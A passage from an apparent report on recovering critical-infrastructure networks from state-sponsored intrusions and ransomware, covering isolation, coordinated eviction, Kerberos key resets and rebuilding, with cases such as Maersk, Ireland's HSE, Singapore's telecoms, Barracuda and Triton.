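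Manual operation worked better for making metal than for handling orders. A competitor told Argus that Hydro was still casting aluminium but could not ship it, because staff had no access to customers' order numbers and delivery addresses. A printed list of orders might have helped more than another engineer. A water utility might similarly need a printed schedule of chemical deliveries.

During the 2015 attack in Ukraine, engineers manually isolated substations, which iTnews describes as improvisation rather than a rehearsed plan. The episode suggests that people who can reach the equipment and know how to use it can work around compromised controls. But the blackout lasted six hours, so it is little evidence of whether the same crews could have run the substations by hand for months.

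None of these organisations spent three months with its vital systems fully isolated. Hydro came closest, but it was repairing its computer systems throughout, and each repair reduced the manual work.

Newer attacks may also make manual operation more dangerous. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 4 December 2026) reported a new campaign against American and British water and energy companies by the group behind earlier attacks on US water utilities. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. Workers who take over a plant by hand need its safety equipment more than usual, because they are doing unfamiliar tasks under pressure.

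### Limits of isolation

Isolation does not remove altered controllers or any other footholds inside the boundary, and disconnection might even trigger damage that the intruder has prepared. An AI agent running on computers inside the boundary would still have control. CISA's own plan starts from this weakness, since it advises operators to assume that attackers will already have some access to their OT in a conflict. The Australian agency therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild the vital systems completely.

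Cutting the intruder off is still worthwhile, because malware that receives no new instructions cannot easily adapt to what responders do, and an outsider with stolen passwords cannot reach the systems that accept them. Responders can then search a smaller network that no one outside is changing.

Some services, though, cannot run without outside connections. A telephone company that disconnected itself from every other network would stop most of its customers' calls. The agencies advise operators that depend on internet-facing systems or scattered sites to strengthen the boundary around whatever must stay connected, and to be able to rebuild quickly. That is sensible, but the remaining connections still give the intruder a possible route in.

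Long isolation also creates risks. Machines miss security updates, and outside specialists can no longer monitor them for signs of trouble. Staff carry files across on USB sticks, which may bring in malware, and the computer that checks the sticks may be missing updates too. Over three months, these problems get worse and the staff get tired.

The most common practical objection is that operators cannot disconnect from suppliers they have never listed. One security-company executive argues that most operators have no such list. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since security companies sell this kind of network mapping, but the undocumented modems in the water attacks support his claim. CISA has begun a pilot to assess whether individual operators can run in isolation, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the regional offices that would do much of the work have lost staff.

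The other objection is cost. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would have to invest, but her agency cannot compel them to because it is not a regulator. It published the guidance partly so that companies could build isolation into their multi-year spending plans. A large transmission company can probably do that, but Braham's mayor said that even one more employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget.

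Some small operators avoid the problem by never making the connections. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, who has worked in the field for 28 years, said he had deliberately kept such technology out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). His staff have to go to the plant to change anything, so they get the practice in manual operation that the FBI and EPA recommend.

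## Removing every foothold in one operation

Isolating the vital systems gives responders time, but they still have to remove the adversary's footholds. Cleaning each machine as soon as somebody finds a problem with it often fails against an entrenched adversary, which can use the machines it still holds to retake the clean ones.

### Cleaning one machine at a time

A standard model of diseases that people can catch more than once shows the difficulty. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

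dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

I is the number of compromised machines and N is the total number of machines. Each compromised machine would lead to β new compromises a day if all the others were clean. The term in brackets is the share of machines that are still clean, so the spread slows as the adversary runs out of new targets. Responders clean a fraction γ of the compromised machines each day.

With 1,000 machines, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the number of compromised machines settles at N(1 − γ/β), which is 600. At that level, the responders clean 120 machines a day and the adversary retakes 120. The team could report 120 repairs every day for a year while the number of compromised machines stayed at 600.

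Cleaning twice as fast would reduce the number of compromised machines to 200, but the team would have to clean more than half of them every day to end the infection at this rate of spread. Slowing the spread may be easier. If new passwords and network barriers cut β to 0.1, the original team could get from 600 compromised machines down to one in about two months, or about one month with no spread at all. But if the barriers then came down with that one machine still compromised, the number would pass 300 again in about three weeks.

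The model fits a program that copies itself better than it fits a spy group such as Volt Typhoon, but a spy group with one remaining foothold can also go back to a server that responders have just cleaned.

### Missing one foothold

Responders might instead find every foothold first and remove them all at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversary has 50 footholds and a search finds each with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and 98% is probably optimistic. To have a 95% chance of finding all 50, responders would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

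A second search of the same quality would cut the chance of a miss to 2% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but they usually are related. For example, a virus scan that misses a stolen password will miss it again when the scan is rerun.

Measures that work on undiscovered footholds help more. If 40 of the 50 are stolen passwords and responders replace every password in the organisation, they no longer need to know which ones the adversary had. Only ten footholds are left to find, and the chance of missing at least one drops from 64% to 18%. This is the best argument for the large, disruptive steps in official removal plans, such as resetting every account and rebuilding every machine that might be compromised.

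In the advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), published through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), American and allied agencies recommend establishing the full extent of the intruders' access and then, where possible, removing all of it at once. They add that a response on one network may lead the intruders to hide better in other organisations' networks.

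The advisory describes many kinds of foothold that one group can have in a telephone company's routers. The intruders added accounts, switched on a hidden login service and ran their tools in an isolated part of the router that administrators rarely monitor. They also recorded administrators' login details crossing the network. If a company changed its passwords but left a compromised router untouched, the intruders could capture the new ones the next time an administrator logged in.

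### Before, during and after removal

CISA divided its SolarWinds guidance into pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction phases. The intruders had moved from victims' own networks into their Microsoft cloud accounts, so an eviction plan had to cover both.

A response team first needs telephones, email accounts and computers that do not depend on the compromised directory. The allied agencies report that Chinese state-sponsored intruders often compromise mail servers and administrators' accounts to watch for signs that they have been detected.

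Responders then decide how far the problem extends. CISA told them to include every computer that shared an account with the affected SolarWinds servers or accepted the same logins. They list the passwords stored or used on those servers, trace each one to the systems it opened, and then do the same for those systems. They also check both the instructions each network device is running and those it will load when it next starts, because an intruder could leave a change that takes effect only after a restart.

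Staff have to leave their computers switched on for as long as possible during the removal so that the changes reach every machine. A laptop that is switched off throughout misses the changes and may bring an old foothold back when it reconnects. CISA suggested confining such machines to a small separate network until somebody has checked them.

Removal starts when the organisation disconnects from the internet for three to five days. CISA allowed an exception for organisations that can be sure they have identified every compromised machine, account and system, and can take only those offline. That would suit a hospital or a power company much better, but few victims of a long intrusion can be so sure. CISA pointed out that an intruder with enough stolen passwords often looks like an ordinary user.

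Next, responders replace the directory's master key, which an intruder could use to forge logins for anybody. If they rebuilt the servers first, the intruder could use a forged login to get into the new ones. While the new key spreads through the directory, responders delete the malicious programs they know about. They then check and restart network devices, and cancel any login tokens nobody can account for, since an intruder may have registered their own phone to approve logins.

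The next step is rebuilding. CISA's rule was to reinstall any machine the intruder had altered, though a machine whose data the intruder had only read might not need it. In many cases, CISA considered it safest to rebuild the whole environment. Administrators change most passwords after the rebuild, because if they type a new password into a machine that is still compromised, the intruder gets it too.

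Responders also separate the cloud accounts from the organisation's own network, clean them and cancel existing logins. Then they restart every server and workstation and check that each step has been carried out on every machine. Any machine that missed a step stays off the network.

Afterwards, senior leaders receive a report on the unfinished work and remaining risk, and decide whether to reconnect. Over the next 60 days, administrators move to dedicated computers and get privileges that expire. CISA warned that these changes would probably disrupt work as well. It also wanted close monitoring for days and weeks after reconnection, because these intruders had shown "extreme patience".

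CISA issued the guidance on 14 May 2021 and gave affected federal agencies until 16 July, or 90 days from discovering further intruder activity, to finish. The single operation is therefore a short, intense stage in a project that takes months.

The plan was also meant for government offices, although CISA encouraged infrastructure operators to adapt it. An operator with good isolation points could run its vital systems separately while responders clean the office network. Taking the office network offline for three to five days would then interrupt email and invoicing but not the electricity supply. The plan is less suited to the vital systems themselves because it involves restarting every server.

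### Changing the master key twice

In Microsoft's directory, a user who logs in receives an electronic ticket, which other computers accept as proof of identity. The domain controllers protect these tickets with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who copies that key can forge a ticket, known as a golden ticket, for any user, including an administrator. Changing the administrator's password does not prevent this, because the intruder does not need it. The database that Volt Typhoon copied from its victims' domain controllers normally contains this key.

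Resetting the krbtgt password once is not enough, because the account stores both its current and previous passwords. This lets the directory keep working while the change reaches every domain controller. After one reset, the stolen key belongs to the previous password and may still work until a second reset removes it.

CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) recommends waiting at least ten hours between the resets, or longer if the organisation has extended its ticket lifetime. Resetting again too early can leave domain controllers accepting different keys, which causes legitimate logins to fail. Microsoft published a script that checks whether every writable domain controller has the new key before the second reset.

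During those ten hours a forged ticket may still work, which is another reason to cut outside access first. The resets also cancel the tickets of every application that relies on the directory, and some non-Windows computers may not be able to get new ones until the old ones expire. If the key has never changed before, old encryption methods may cause further faults. An operator whose control-room staff log in through the office directory should rehearse the resets to find these problems before the real operation.

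Changing the key is useful only if the intruder cannot copy the new one. A malicious program still running on a domain controller could copy it, and the organisation would have gone through the disruption for nothing.

### A catalogue of countermeasures

The SolarWinds guidance listed what to do but not how. CISA's Eviction Strategies Tool, which MITRE built under contract, supplies many of the missing instructions. Responders enter the techniques they saw the intruder use, or describe them in plain language, and a web application matches these to entries in a database of countermeasures. They can export the resulting plan to Word or Excel and edit it.

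CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and put them in the correct order. The tool started with more than 100 countermeasures, and CISA's *Add Additional Countermeasures* lists 152. The entry on the master key, for example, adds to the older guidance by explaining why to reset the key, what to check beforehand, what might break and how to carry out the reset.

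Ready-made plans save time when the intruder is a known group. CISA's *Create Playbook from a Template* matches 46 techniques from the SolarWinds intrusion with 58 countermeasures, and 37 of Volt Typhoon's techniques with 39 countermeasures. A separate template for restoring control of a directory has 42, and another has 100 more for general clean-up. These figures give some idea of the work involved, since many of the steps apply to every machine or account.

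The tool works only from what responders enter, so the plan may leave out any technique they have not noticed, and a complete-looking document could make them too confident. The templates reduce this risk by including techniques that the group used elsewhere. Most of the 152 entries concern Windows and Microsoft's cloud, with a few for Cisco network devices. None of their titles mentions an industrial controller, so a water company would get a good plan for its office systems but very little for its pumps. CISA's announcement included no results from real removals.

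### Operation Cyber Guardian

Singapore carried out one of the largest publicly known attempts to remove an intruder from a country's telephone networks while the networks stayed in use. UNC3886, a group that security researchers link to China, had targeted all four of the country's major operators, M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026).

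In one case, the group used a flaw with no known fix to get past an operator's firewall and took a small amount of technical data, probably about the network itself. In another, it used rootkits, programs that hide themselves and other malicious software from the machine's owner. Defenders could not rely on the machines to list everything running on them and had to check the networks comprehensively.

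The operators noticed the activity and told the authorities. More than 100 defenders from six government agencies then worked with them for over eleven months. According to Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, one team contained the attack and collected evidence, while others studied the networks and hunted for further signs of the group. They followed a classified plan from 2020, which sets out what government and companies should each do during an attack. They had practised it for several years but had never used it in a real operation.

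In one instance, the group reached a few critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. The authorities have found no evidence that it took customer records or interrupted telephone or internet service. Defenders closed its access points and expanded monitoring. The operators have since added joint searches for intruders and test attacks on their own networks.

Four companies and six agencies worked together for most of a year, and no outage came to public attention. That is encouraging for anyone who has to remove an intruder from a service that cannot stop. However, the official statement covers disruption by the attacker, not any brief interruptions the defenders may have caused, for example by restarting equipment at night.

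The public record also lacks most of what another country would need to copy the operation. The Record's *Singapore says China-linked hackers targeted telecom providers in major spying campaign* noted that the authorities gave no detailed technical account. They have not disclosed when the group first got in, how many footholds it had or how much the work cost. It is also not known whether defenders closed the access points on one night or over many months, so the case does not show whether a single coordinated removal works better than a gradual one.

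When the government first disclosed the attack on 18 July 2025, it withheld details to protect the ongoing operation, but it named the group. If the operation was still going in February 2026, it could have been at least four months old in July, and the intruders would have learned from the announcement that they had been found. The defenders may have already contained the group, or thought it knew it had been detected. Teo later described UNC3886 as persistent even after detection, which suggests that the government did not expect publicity to drive it away.

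She was also careful to say that the operation had limited the attackers' activities "for now" and that they had not got further into the networks "so far". She expected them to try to regain "a firmer foothold". That wording could describe a group that is outside and trying to return, but it doesn't rule out one that still has a weak foothold somewhere.

### Telling whether the intruder has gone

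American telephone companies made stronger claims, which drew much more doubt. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored spy group, broke into at least nine of them and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump during his presidential campaign. In late December 2024, AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were secure.

AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time," Cybersecurity Dive reported. Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this. Neither statement quite means that every foothold is gone, because an intruder who is lying low produces no activity to detect, and one who has been contained may still be inside the network.

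Days earlier, White House official Anne Neuberger had declined to confirm that the group was out of any of the networks. She said she would be more confident once the companies had made their networks defensible. She also said investigators would probably never know the full extent of the intrusion, because the group had erased logs and many companies had not kept adequate ones.

When logs are missing, responders cannot reconstruct everything the intruder did, so they do not know how many footholds to look for. After the removal, they also cannot tell whether the intruder is gone or somebody is deleting the records.

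A quiet period is stronger evidence that the intruder is gone if a surviving intruder would be noticed often. For example, if the earlier search left a 64% chance of a missed foothold and six months then pass with no sign of an intruder, the chance that one remains drops to about 3% if it would be noticeable in half of all months, but only to about 48% if it is careful enough to be noticeable in one month in ten. AT&T and Verizon made their announcements too soon for a long quiet period to provide much evidence, though Verizon said it had seen nothing "for some time".

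An outside assessment could carry more weight. AT&T and Verizon both hired the security firm Mandiant to assess the incident and verify how far they had contained it, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for the results. In February 2026 she wrote that neither company had provided them and that both had apparently stopped Mandiant from doing so (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*). Mandiant and AT&T declined to comment, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026).

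Cantwell also cited reports that the group was probably still inside American networks. She was campaigning for stricter rules, and the companies had an interest in reassuring their customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Slams Efforts by Brendan Carr’s FCC* quotes the telecommunications regulator's admission, in a draft ruling, that vulnerabilities "are still being exploited", but that does not establish that AT&T or Verizon still had intruders.

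The companies have a fair reason not to publish a list of their weaknesses, but it doesn't justify refusing to let a Senate committee or a regulator read the assessments in private. Outsiders know that the assessments exist, but not what Mandiant examined, what it found or whether it looked for new footholds after the clean-up, so they can't tell whether the companies' claims are true.

T-Mobile's position was simpler. Its staff noticed unauthorised users running commands on network devices, and people familiar with the matter said the intruders had reached only a limited number of them, including one router. The company knew how the intruders had entered and was highly confident that the route was closed, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024). The security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre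 in Bellevue, Washington, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

With only three footholds, each with a 98% chance of being found, the chance of missing at least one would be about 6%. Catching an intruder early, while there are few footholds, therefore makes the removal easier and the claim of success more believable. T-Mobile's account still comes from the company and unnamed people who knew about the incident, but it includes an entry point and a small set of affected devices that an outsider with access could check.

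A better test would combine several kinds of evidence. The allied agencies recommend comparing routers' settings with the last authorised versions and their internal software with the manufacturer's values. They also advise against relying on a router's own logs to detect intruders in its sealed-off section, so the logs need to be copied to a system the intruder cannot reach. CISA tells staff to watch for failed logins after a mass password change. Many will come from forgotten equipment still using an old password, but one from an unfamiliar address may be the intruder trying a stolen password. That would be good evidence that the reset worked, and a warning that the intruder is still trying to get in.

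Even a complete removal may not last if breaking in again is easy. A telephone company can clean every machine it owns and still be attacked through another company's network. This appears to have happened to T-Mobile, whose attackers came through a connected landline provider, according to Axios' *T-Mobile says it stopped hackers from breaching systems* (2024). A 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but CISA kept it from the public for four years, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). Former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used one of those weaknesses for early reconnaissance, though not to get in.

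Intruders can also rebuild what they lose. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group assembled another network after the American action. An operator that has removed such a group should therefore expect to need its removal plan again and update it while the staff who carried it out still remember what went wrong.

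## Rebuilding from copies the intruder never touched

Reinstalling systems, as CISA's removal plan requires, helps only if responders have a clean copy to install from. The most recent backup is usually the best one after an ordinary breakdown, but after a long intrusion it may contain the intruder's programs. A destructive attack may leave no backup at all.

### The order of rebuilding

When a computer starts, each layer of software loads the next and can tamper with it. Responders therefore rebuild from the bottom up:

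1. **Hardware and firmware.** Firmware is the built-in program that runs before anything else. Responders compare it with the manufacturer's reference values, reload it or replace the machine.
2. **Installation files.** They download fresh copies from the supplier and check each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file.
3. **The directory.** They restore or rebuild it and replace its keys and passwords.
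4. **Applications.** They reinstall these from the suppliers' files, starting with whatever the other applications need.
5. **Data.** This comes last, after a check, because documents and settings can carry malicious instructions too.

A team that builds 1,000 laptops from one infected master copy gives the intruder 1,000 new footholds. A matching hash shows only that the supplier issued the file, which could still be infected. NotPetya's creators hid a back door in a software company's own updates. Those updates might well have passed a hash check.

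Responders also have to decide how far back to go. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) warns that backups made after malicious software has altered a machine will impair recovery. The right date can differ from machine to machine. In the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, criminals infected the first office computer on 18 March but did not reach the service's own servers until 7 May, according to PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). An April backup would probably have been clean for a server but not for that first computer. After an intrusion as long as Volt Typhoon's, few organisations would have a copy old enough. Most would do better to install the programs afresh and take only the data from a recent backup.

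### Backups that administrators can delete

Administrators need to delete old backups when the disks fill up, often with the same accounts they use for everything else. An intruder who steals one of those accounts can delete the backups too. Adam Banks, technology chief of the shipping company Maersk when NotPetya struck, argued in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that any backup attached to the network should count as already lost.

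His remedy was to disconnect backup disks in weekly rotation, though an attack may still destroy up to a week of work. Write-once storage is more convenient because it stays connected, and nobody can delete a copy before a set date. It needs its own accounts outside the main directory, or an intruder may be able to change the settings. Staff also have to practise restoring from whatever they keep. Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack, called a routine for testing offline backups "absolutely critical" in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

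### Maersk loses its directory

Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping containers, used a program called M.E.Doc to file its Ukrainian tax returns. Hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence had broken into the company that made M.E.Doc, according to *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). On 22 June 2017, Maersk's Ukrainian office installed an infected update on a server. On 26 June, an administrator with rights over the whole network logged in to that server, and the malware collected the login details. The next day, the malware spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes.

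Staff disconnected the network too late. It took them about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight according to Banks. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The company lost 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Banks guessed that the damage would have stopped at 400 or 500 machines if administrators had held administrative privileges only while performing tasks that needed them.

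The recovery team found backups of most individual servers, although the index to them was on an infected machine. It found no backup of the directory. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, each holding a copy of it, and had planned to restore any that failed from the others. That would have worked after a fire in one office, but NotPetya destroyed every controller that was connected.

A power cut at a West African office had disconnected one domain controller before the malware arrived, and Maersk flew that machine's disk to Europe. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

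Accounts disagree about where the office was. Steinberg and colleagues, drawing on earlier journalism, place it in Ghana. They write that the connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. Banks places the office in Lagos, Nigeria, and says the company jet collected the disk there. Powell also says Lagos, but in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* the disk goes to Copenhagen. Banks's account deserves more weight because he ran the recovery, but he was speaking eight years later, and Powell's support for Lagos is weaker because he had not yet joined the company in 2017. Nigeria is more likely, but not certain. A handover in Nigeria could explain how the two countries were confused.

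Maersk's surviving disk was good enough to rebuild from because NotPetya was designed to destroy data and had never reached the directory on it. If Maersk had been removing a spy who had spent years creating accounts, the same disk would have brought those accounts back, so survival alone does not make a disk a known-good copy.

### Ten days or five weeks

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. That pace would have meant finishing a PC every 19 seconds, day and night. Shepherd, in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, quotes him as saying the work would normally take six months.

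Two other accounts describe a slower rebuild. Banks gave a timeline in 2019, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*. Deloitte, a consultancy Maersk hired to help, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding the "entire technology estate" took five weeks.

| Account | Work | Time | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snabe | 45,000 PCs | 10 days | 4,500 |
| Snabe | 4,000 servers | 10 days | 400 |
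| Banks | 2,000 laptops | First 9 days | About 220 |
| Banks | 49,000 laptops | 4 weeks | 1,750 |
| Deloitte | More than 60,000 laptop builds | 5 weeks | About 1,700 |
| Deloitte | Security checks on 1,200 new servers | 10 days | 120 |

Banks and Deloitte agree closely on the laptops. The server checks are consistent with their accounts, since checking 4,000 servers at 120 a day would take 33 days. Snabe's ten days is probably how long Maersk took to get its most important systems working, while the larger figures cover the whole job. Even five weeks leaves out the last repairs. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and Banks put it at three.

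The directory delayed everything else at first. Powell said recovering it took nine days, and that companies should aim for 24 hours because they cannot repair anything else without it. After that, the pace depended on how fast people could install Windows. Maersk designed a new standard version in the first three days and trained sales and support staff to load it, which freed the technicians for harder work. It planned to send the software on USB sticks, but the shops did not have enough. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto sticks.

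By Banks's figures, Maersk built about 2,500 laptops a day once it had the directory. If it had reached that pace after one day instead of nine, it would have finished the laptops in about three weeks instead of four. Having the directory earlier would also have helped the business before the laptops were finished, because the applications depended on it too.

Banks could also have repaired the damaged machines. He says Microsoft found a way to break the encryption, but someone would have had to apply it to each machine separately. He believes reinstalling saved eight to ten days.

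### Moving containers without computers

Maersk kept control of its ships throughout, but Steinberg and colleagues report that 17 of its 76 port terminals were paralysed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017), the chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. The Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Employees took orders through WhatsApp and private Gmail accounts and tracked cargo on paper and Post-it notes.

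Snabe said volumes fell by only 20% and staff handled the other 80% by hand, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Figures from the time support the first claim. Maersk lost about 70,000 forty-foot containers to rivals in the first two weeks of July, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact*. The company had carried 2.7 million in the previous quarter, or about 415,000 every two weeks, so the loss was about 17%.

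Maersk's staff handled most of the trade by hand for a few days, then with a mixture of manual work and half-restored systems for another week or two. Existing customers could book again on 29 June, two days after the attack, according to Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017). By 3 July the company had reopened its key applications, Fortune (2017) reported.

Maersk also needed other organisations to cooperate. Banks said that the authorities knew what had happened, so for four weeks they let Maersk move goods through ports without customs clearance and file the papers afterwards. His claim that 95% of containers still arrived on time is harder to accept, because terminals were closed and Powell said that Maersk could not tell what was in its containers.

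Maersk told investors that the attack would cost $200–300 million. In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for recovery. In 2025, he put it at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. No public source explains the increase. The two earlier estimates are closer to each other and were made sooner after the attack.

### Ireland's health service

At about 1:00 on 14 May 2021, criminals set off the Conti ransomware inside Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health care. The HSE switched off all its computer systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This shut the attackers out, but it also cut off access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, including systems that the ransomware had not touched.

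Staff went back to pen and paper. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat urgent patients, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General.

The technical teams first tried to restore from backups, but they would have had to work mainly from disks and tapes, one system at a time. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC thought it highly likely that a good deal of data would have been lost. The attackers posted a decryption key on 20 May, although the HSE had refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. Mandiant tested the key, figured out how the attackers' tool worked and wrote a replacement, which staff had to load onto each device.

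Even with the decryption key, the HSE took until 21 September, 130 days after the attack, to restore all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. It had restored about half the applications by 14 June, an average of 18 a day, but averaged only about five a day over the next 99 days.

Decrypting a computer makes it work again but, unlike reinstalling it, leaves in place anything else the intruder put there. Mandiant therefore had to check hospitals for traces of the attackers before the hospitals could reconnect. Those where the attackers had been active came back in three stages, first with internal systems only, then with selected internet services, and finally with normal access.

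The HSE and Maersk had similar numbers of devices and applications, but Maersk restored its global applications in two weeks and the HSE took longer. The HSE had its directory back within days, so the directory does not explain the difference. It was the only part of the HSE's technology with a documented plan for recovering from ransomware on this scale, according to The Stack. The response teams had no list of which clinical systems mattered most, and PwC found that this kept them from starting with the most urgent work.

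The HSE's systems had also grown piecemeal over many years, and many were old. Maersk could put the same new version of Windows on tens of thousands of laptops, whereas a hospital's imaging archive and its laboratory software each need somebody who understands them. Maersk also had more help. Banks says that Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, though Deloitte puts its own team at just over 130.

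The HSE recorded €51 million in costs from the attack for 2021. That figure excludes hospitals run by voluntary bodies and the hours staff spent keeping paper records and typing them in later. Some data was never recovered. The HSE also estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years, but much of that work was already needed before the attack.

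### Jaguar Land Rover's phased restart

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also shut down its systems after discovering an attack at the end of August 2025. Its factories stopped on 1 September and began to restart on 8 October.

JLR brought back some office systems first. In late September it restored invoicing so that it could clear its debts to suppliers. It also restored its spare-parts warehouse and the financial system for selling cars to dealers. The engine and battery plants came next, along with the shops that press and paint car bodies, and then the assembly lines. Production was back to normal by mid-November.

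The company has published little about the technical work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was waiting for a directory, staff or investigators. The order of the restart suggests that some operations had to wait for others. An assembly line needs engines and bodies, and a supplier that has not been paid may be unable to deliver parts. A modern car factory also has no manual fallback comparable to the paper records that Maersk's staff could use for containers.

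JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter to September. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that rates the severity of cyber-attacks, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The £1.9 billion is a modelled estimate that includes JLR's own lost production, but it is nearly ten times the direct cost. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect JLR's suppliers. A company deciding how much to spend on faster recovery would normally count only its own losses, so it would spend less than is best for the country.

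### When the machine has to be replaced

Reinstalling works only if the owner can overwrite everything the intruder might have changed. Owners often can't do this with appliances, which are sealed computers sold to do one job. They usually can't inspect the software, and they install updates through the same system that the intruder may control.

In May 2023 the American company Barracuda Networks found that attackers were using a previously unknown flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters incoming email. The attacks had begun by October 2022. Barracuda sent out a patch within days, but on 6 June it told customers to replace every compromised appliance immediately, even if it had been patched, and offered free replacements. Mandiant, which investigated, linked the attackers to China and said about 5% of active appliances showed known signs of compromise. In August the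 FBI said the patches were ineffective and patched appliances remained at risk.

A patch closes the hole an intruder used to get in, but it does not remove programs the intruder has already installed. Barracuda could have tried to clean each appliance remotely, but the attackers changed their malware when they saw the repairs begin, and Barracuda would have had to trust reports from machines the attackers controlled.

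Mandiant found that the attackers had hidden one of their programs in the configuration database of some appliances, so a backup of the settings would include it. A customer who restored that backup onto a replacement appliance could install the attackers' program on clean hardware. It was safer to re-enter the settings by hand.

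## Industrial controllers and safety systems

Controllers, like email filters, are sealed appliances, but they are harder to replace. Messages wait in a queue while a filter is unplugged, whereas a pump may stop or keep running unregulated without its controller. The need to keep physical equipment under control complicates most of the methods normally used on office networks.

Responders would scan an office network by sending test messages to every device to see which ones reply. On an industrial network, a burst of unexpected messages can freeze an older controller while it is running a pump, because many of these controllers have small processors and network software written for only a few kinds of message. Listening to existing traffic is safer, but it misses any device that stays silent.

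Restarting a controller is also risky because it sends no commands while it restarts, and its outputs usually fall back to a preset state, such as a closed valve. If that valve supplies cooling water to a machine, the machine's own protection may shut it down (a "trip"). Operators therefore save most repairs for planned outages. In a plant that runs continuously, the next outage may be months away, so an infected controller may have to keep working long after responders have found it.

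### When the screens are wrong

Control-room screens show only what the control system reports, and an intruder can falsify that. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010. It recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it changed the centrifuges' speed. It also hid its altered instructions from engineers who inspected the controllers through an infected workstation. Staff could see that centrifuges were failing, but nothing on their instruments gave them reason to suspect the controllers.

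Simple arithmetic can expose crudely falsified readings. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, and its meters show 120 cubic metres of water flowing in each hour and 100 flowing out. The level should rise by 20/50, or 0.4 metres an hour. If the screen shows a steady level all morning, at least one of the three readings is wrong.

An intruder who understands the process can falsify all three so that they agree. Someone then has to look into the tank or read a gauge that isn't connected to the control network.

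### Triton at a Saudi refinery

In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The controllers, Triconex models made by the French company Schneider Electric, were meant to protect the plant when everything else had failed. They monitored processes such as burners and sulphur recovery, and could shut them down without human approval.

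The intruders were in the office network by May, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), a reconstruction from public reports. They came through a badly configured firewall, stole an administrator's login and reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. A Triconex controller accepts new code only when its physical key is turned to "program". Staff had left the key in that position on controllers in use and left the cabinets unlocked, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*.

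At the start of June, the intruders loaded an early version of their malware, now called Triton, onto one controller. Within minutes the controller detected a fault and shut down the plant, which stayed offline for a week.

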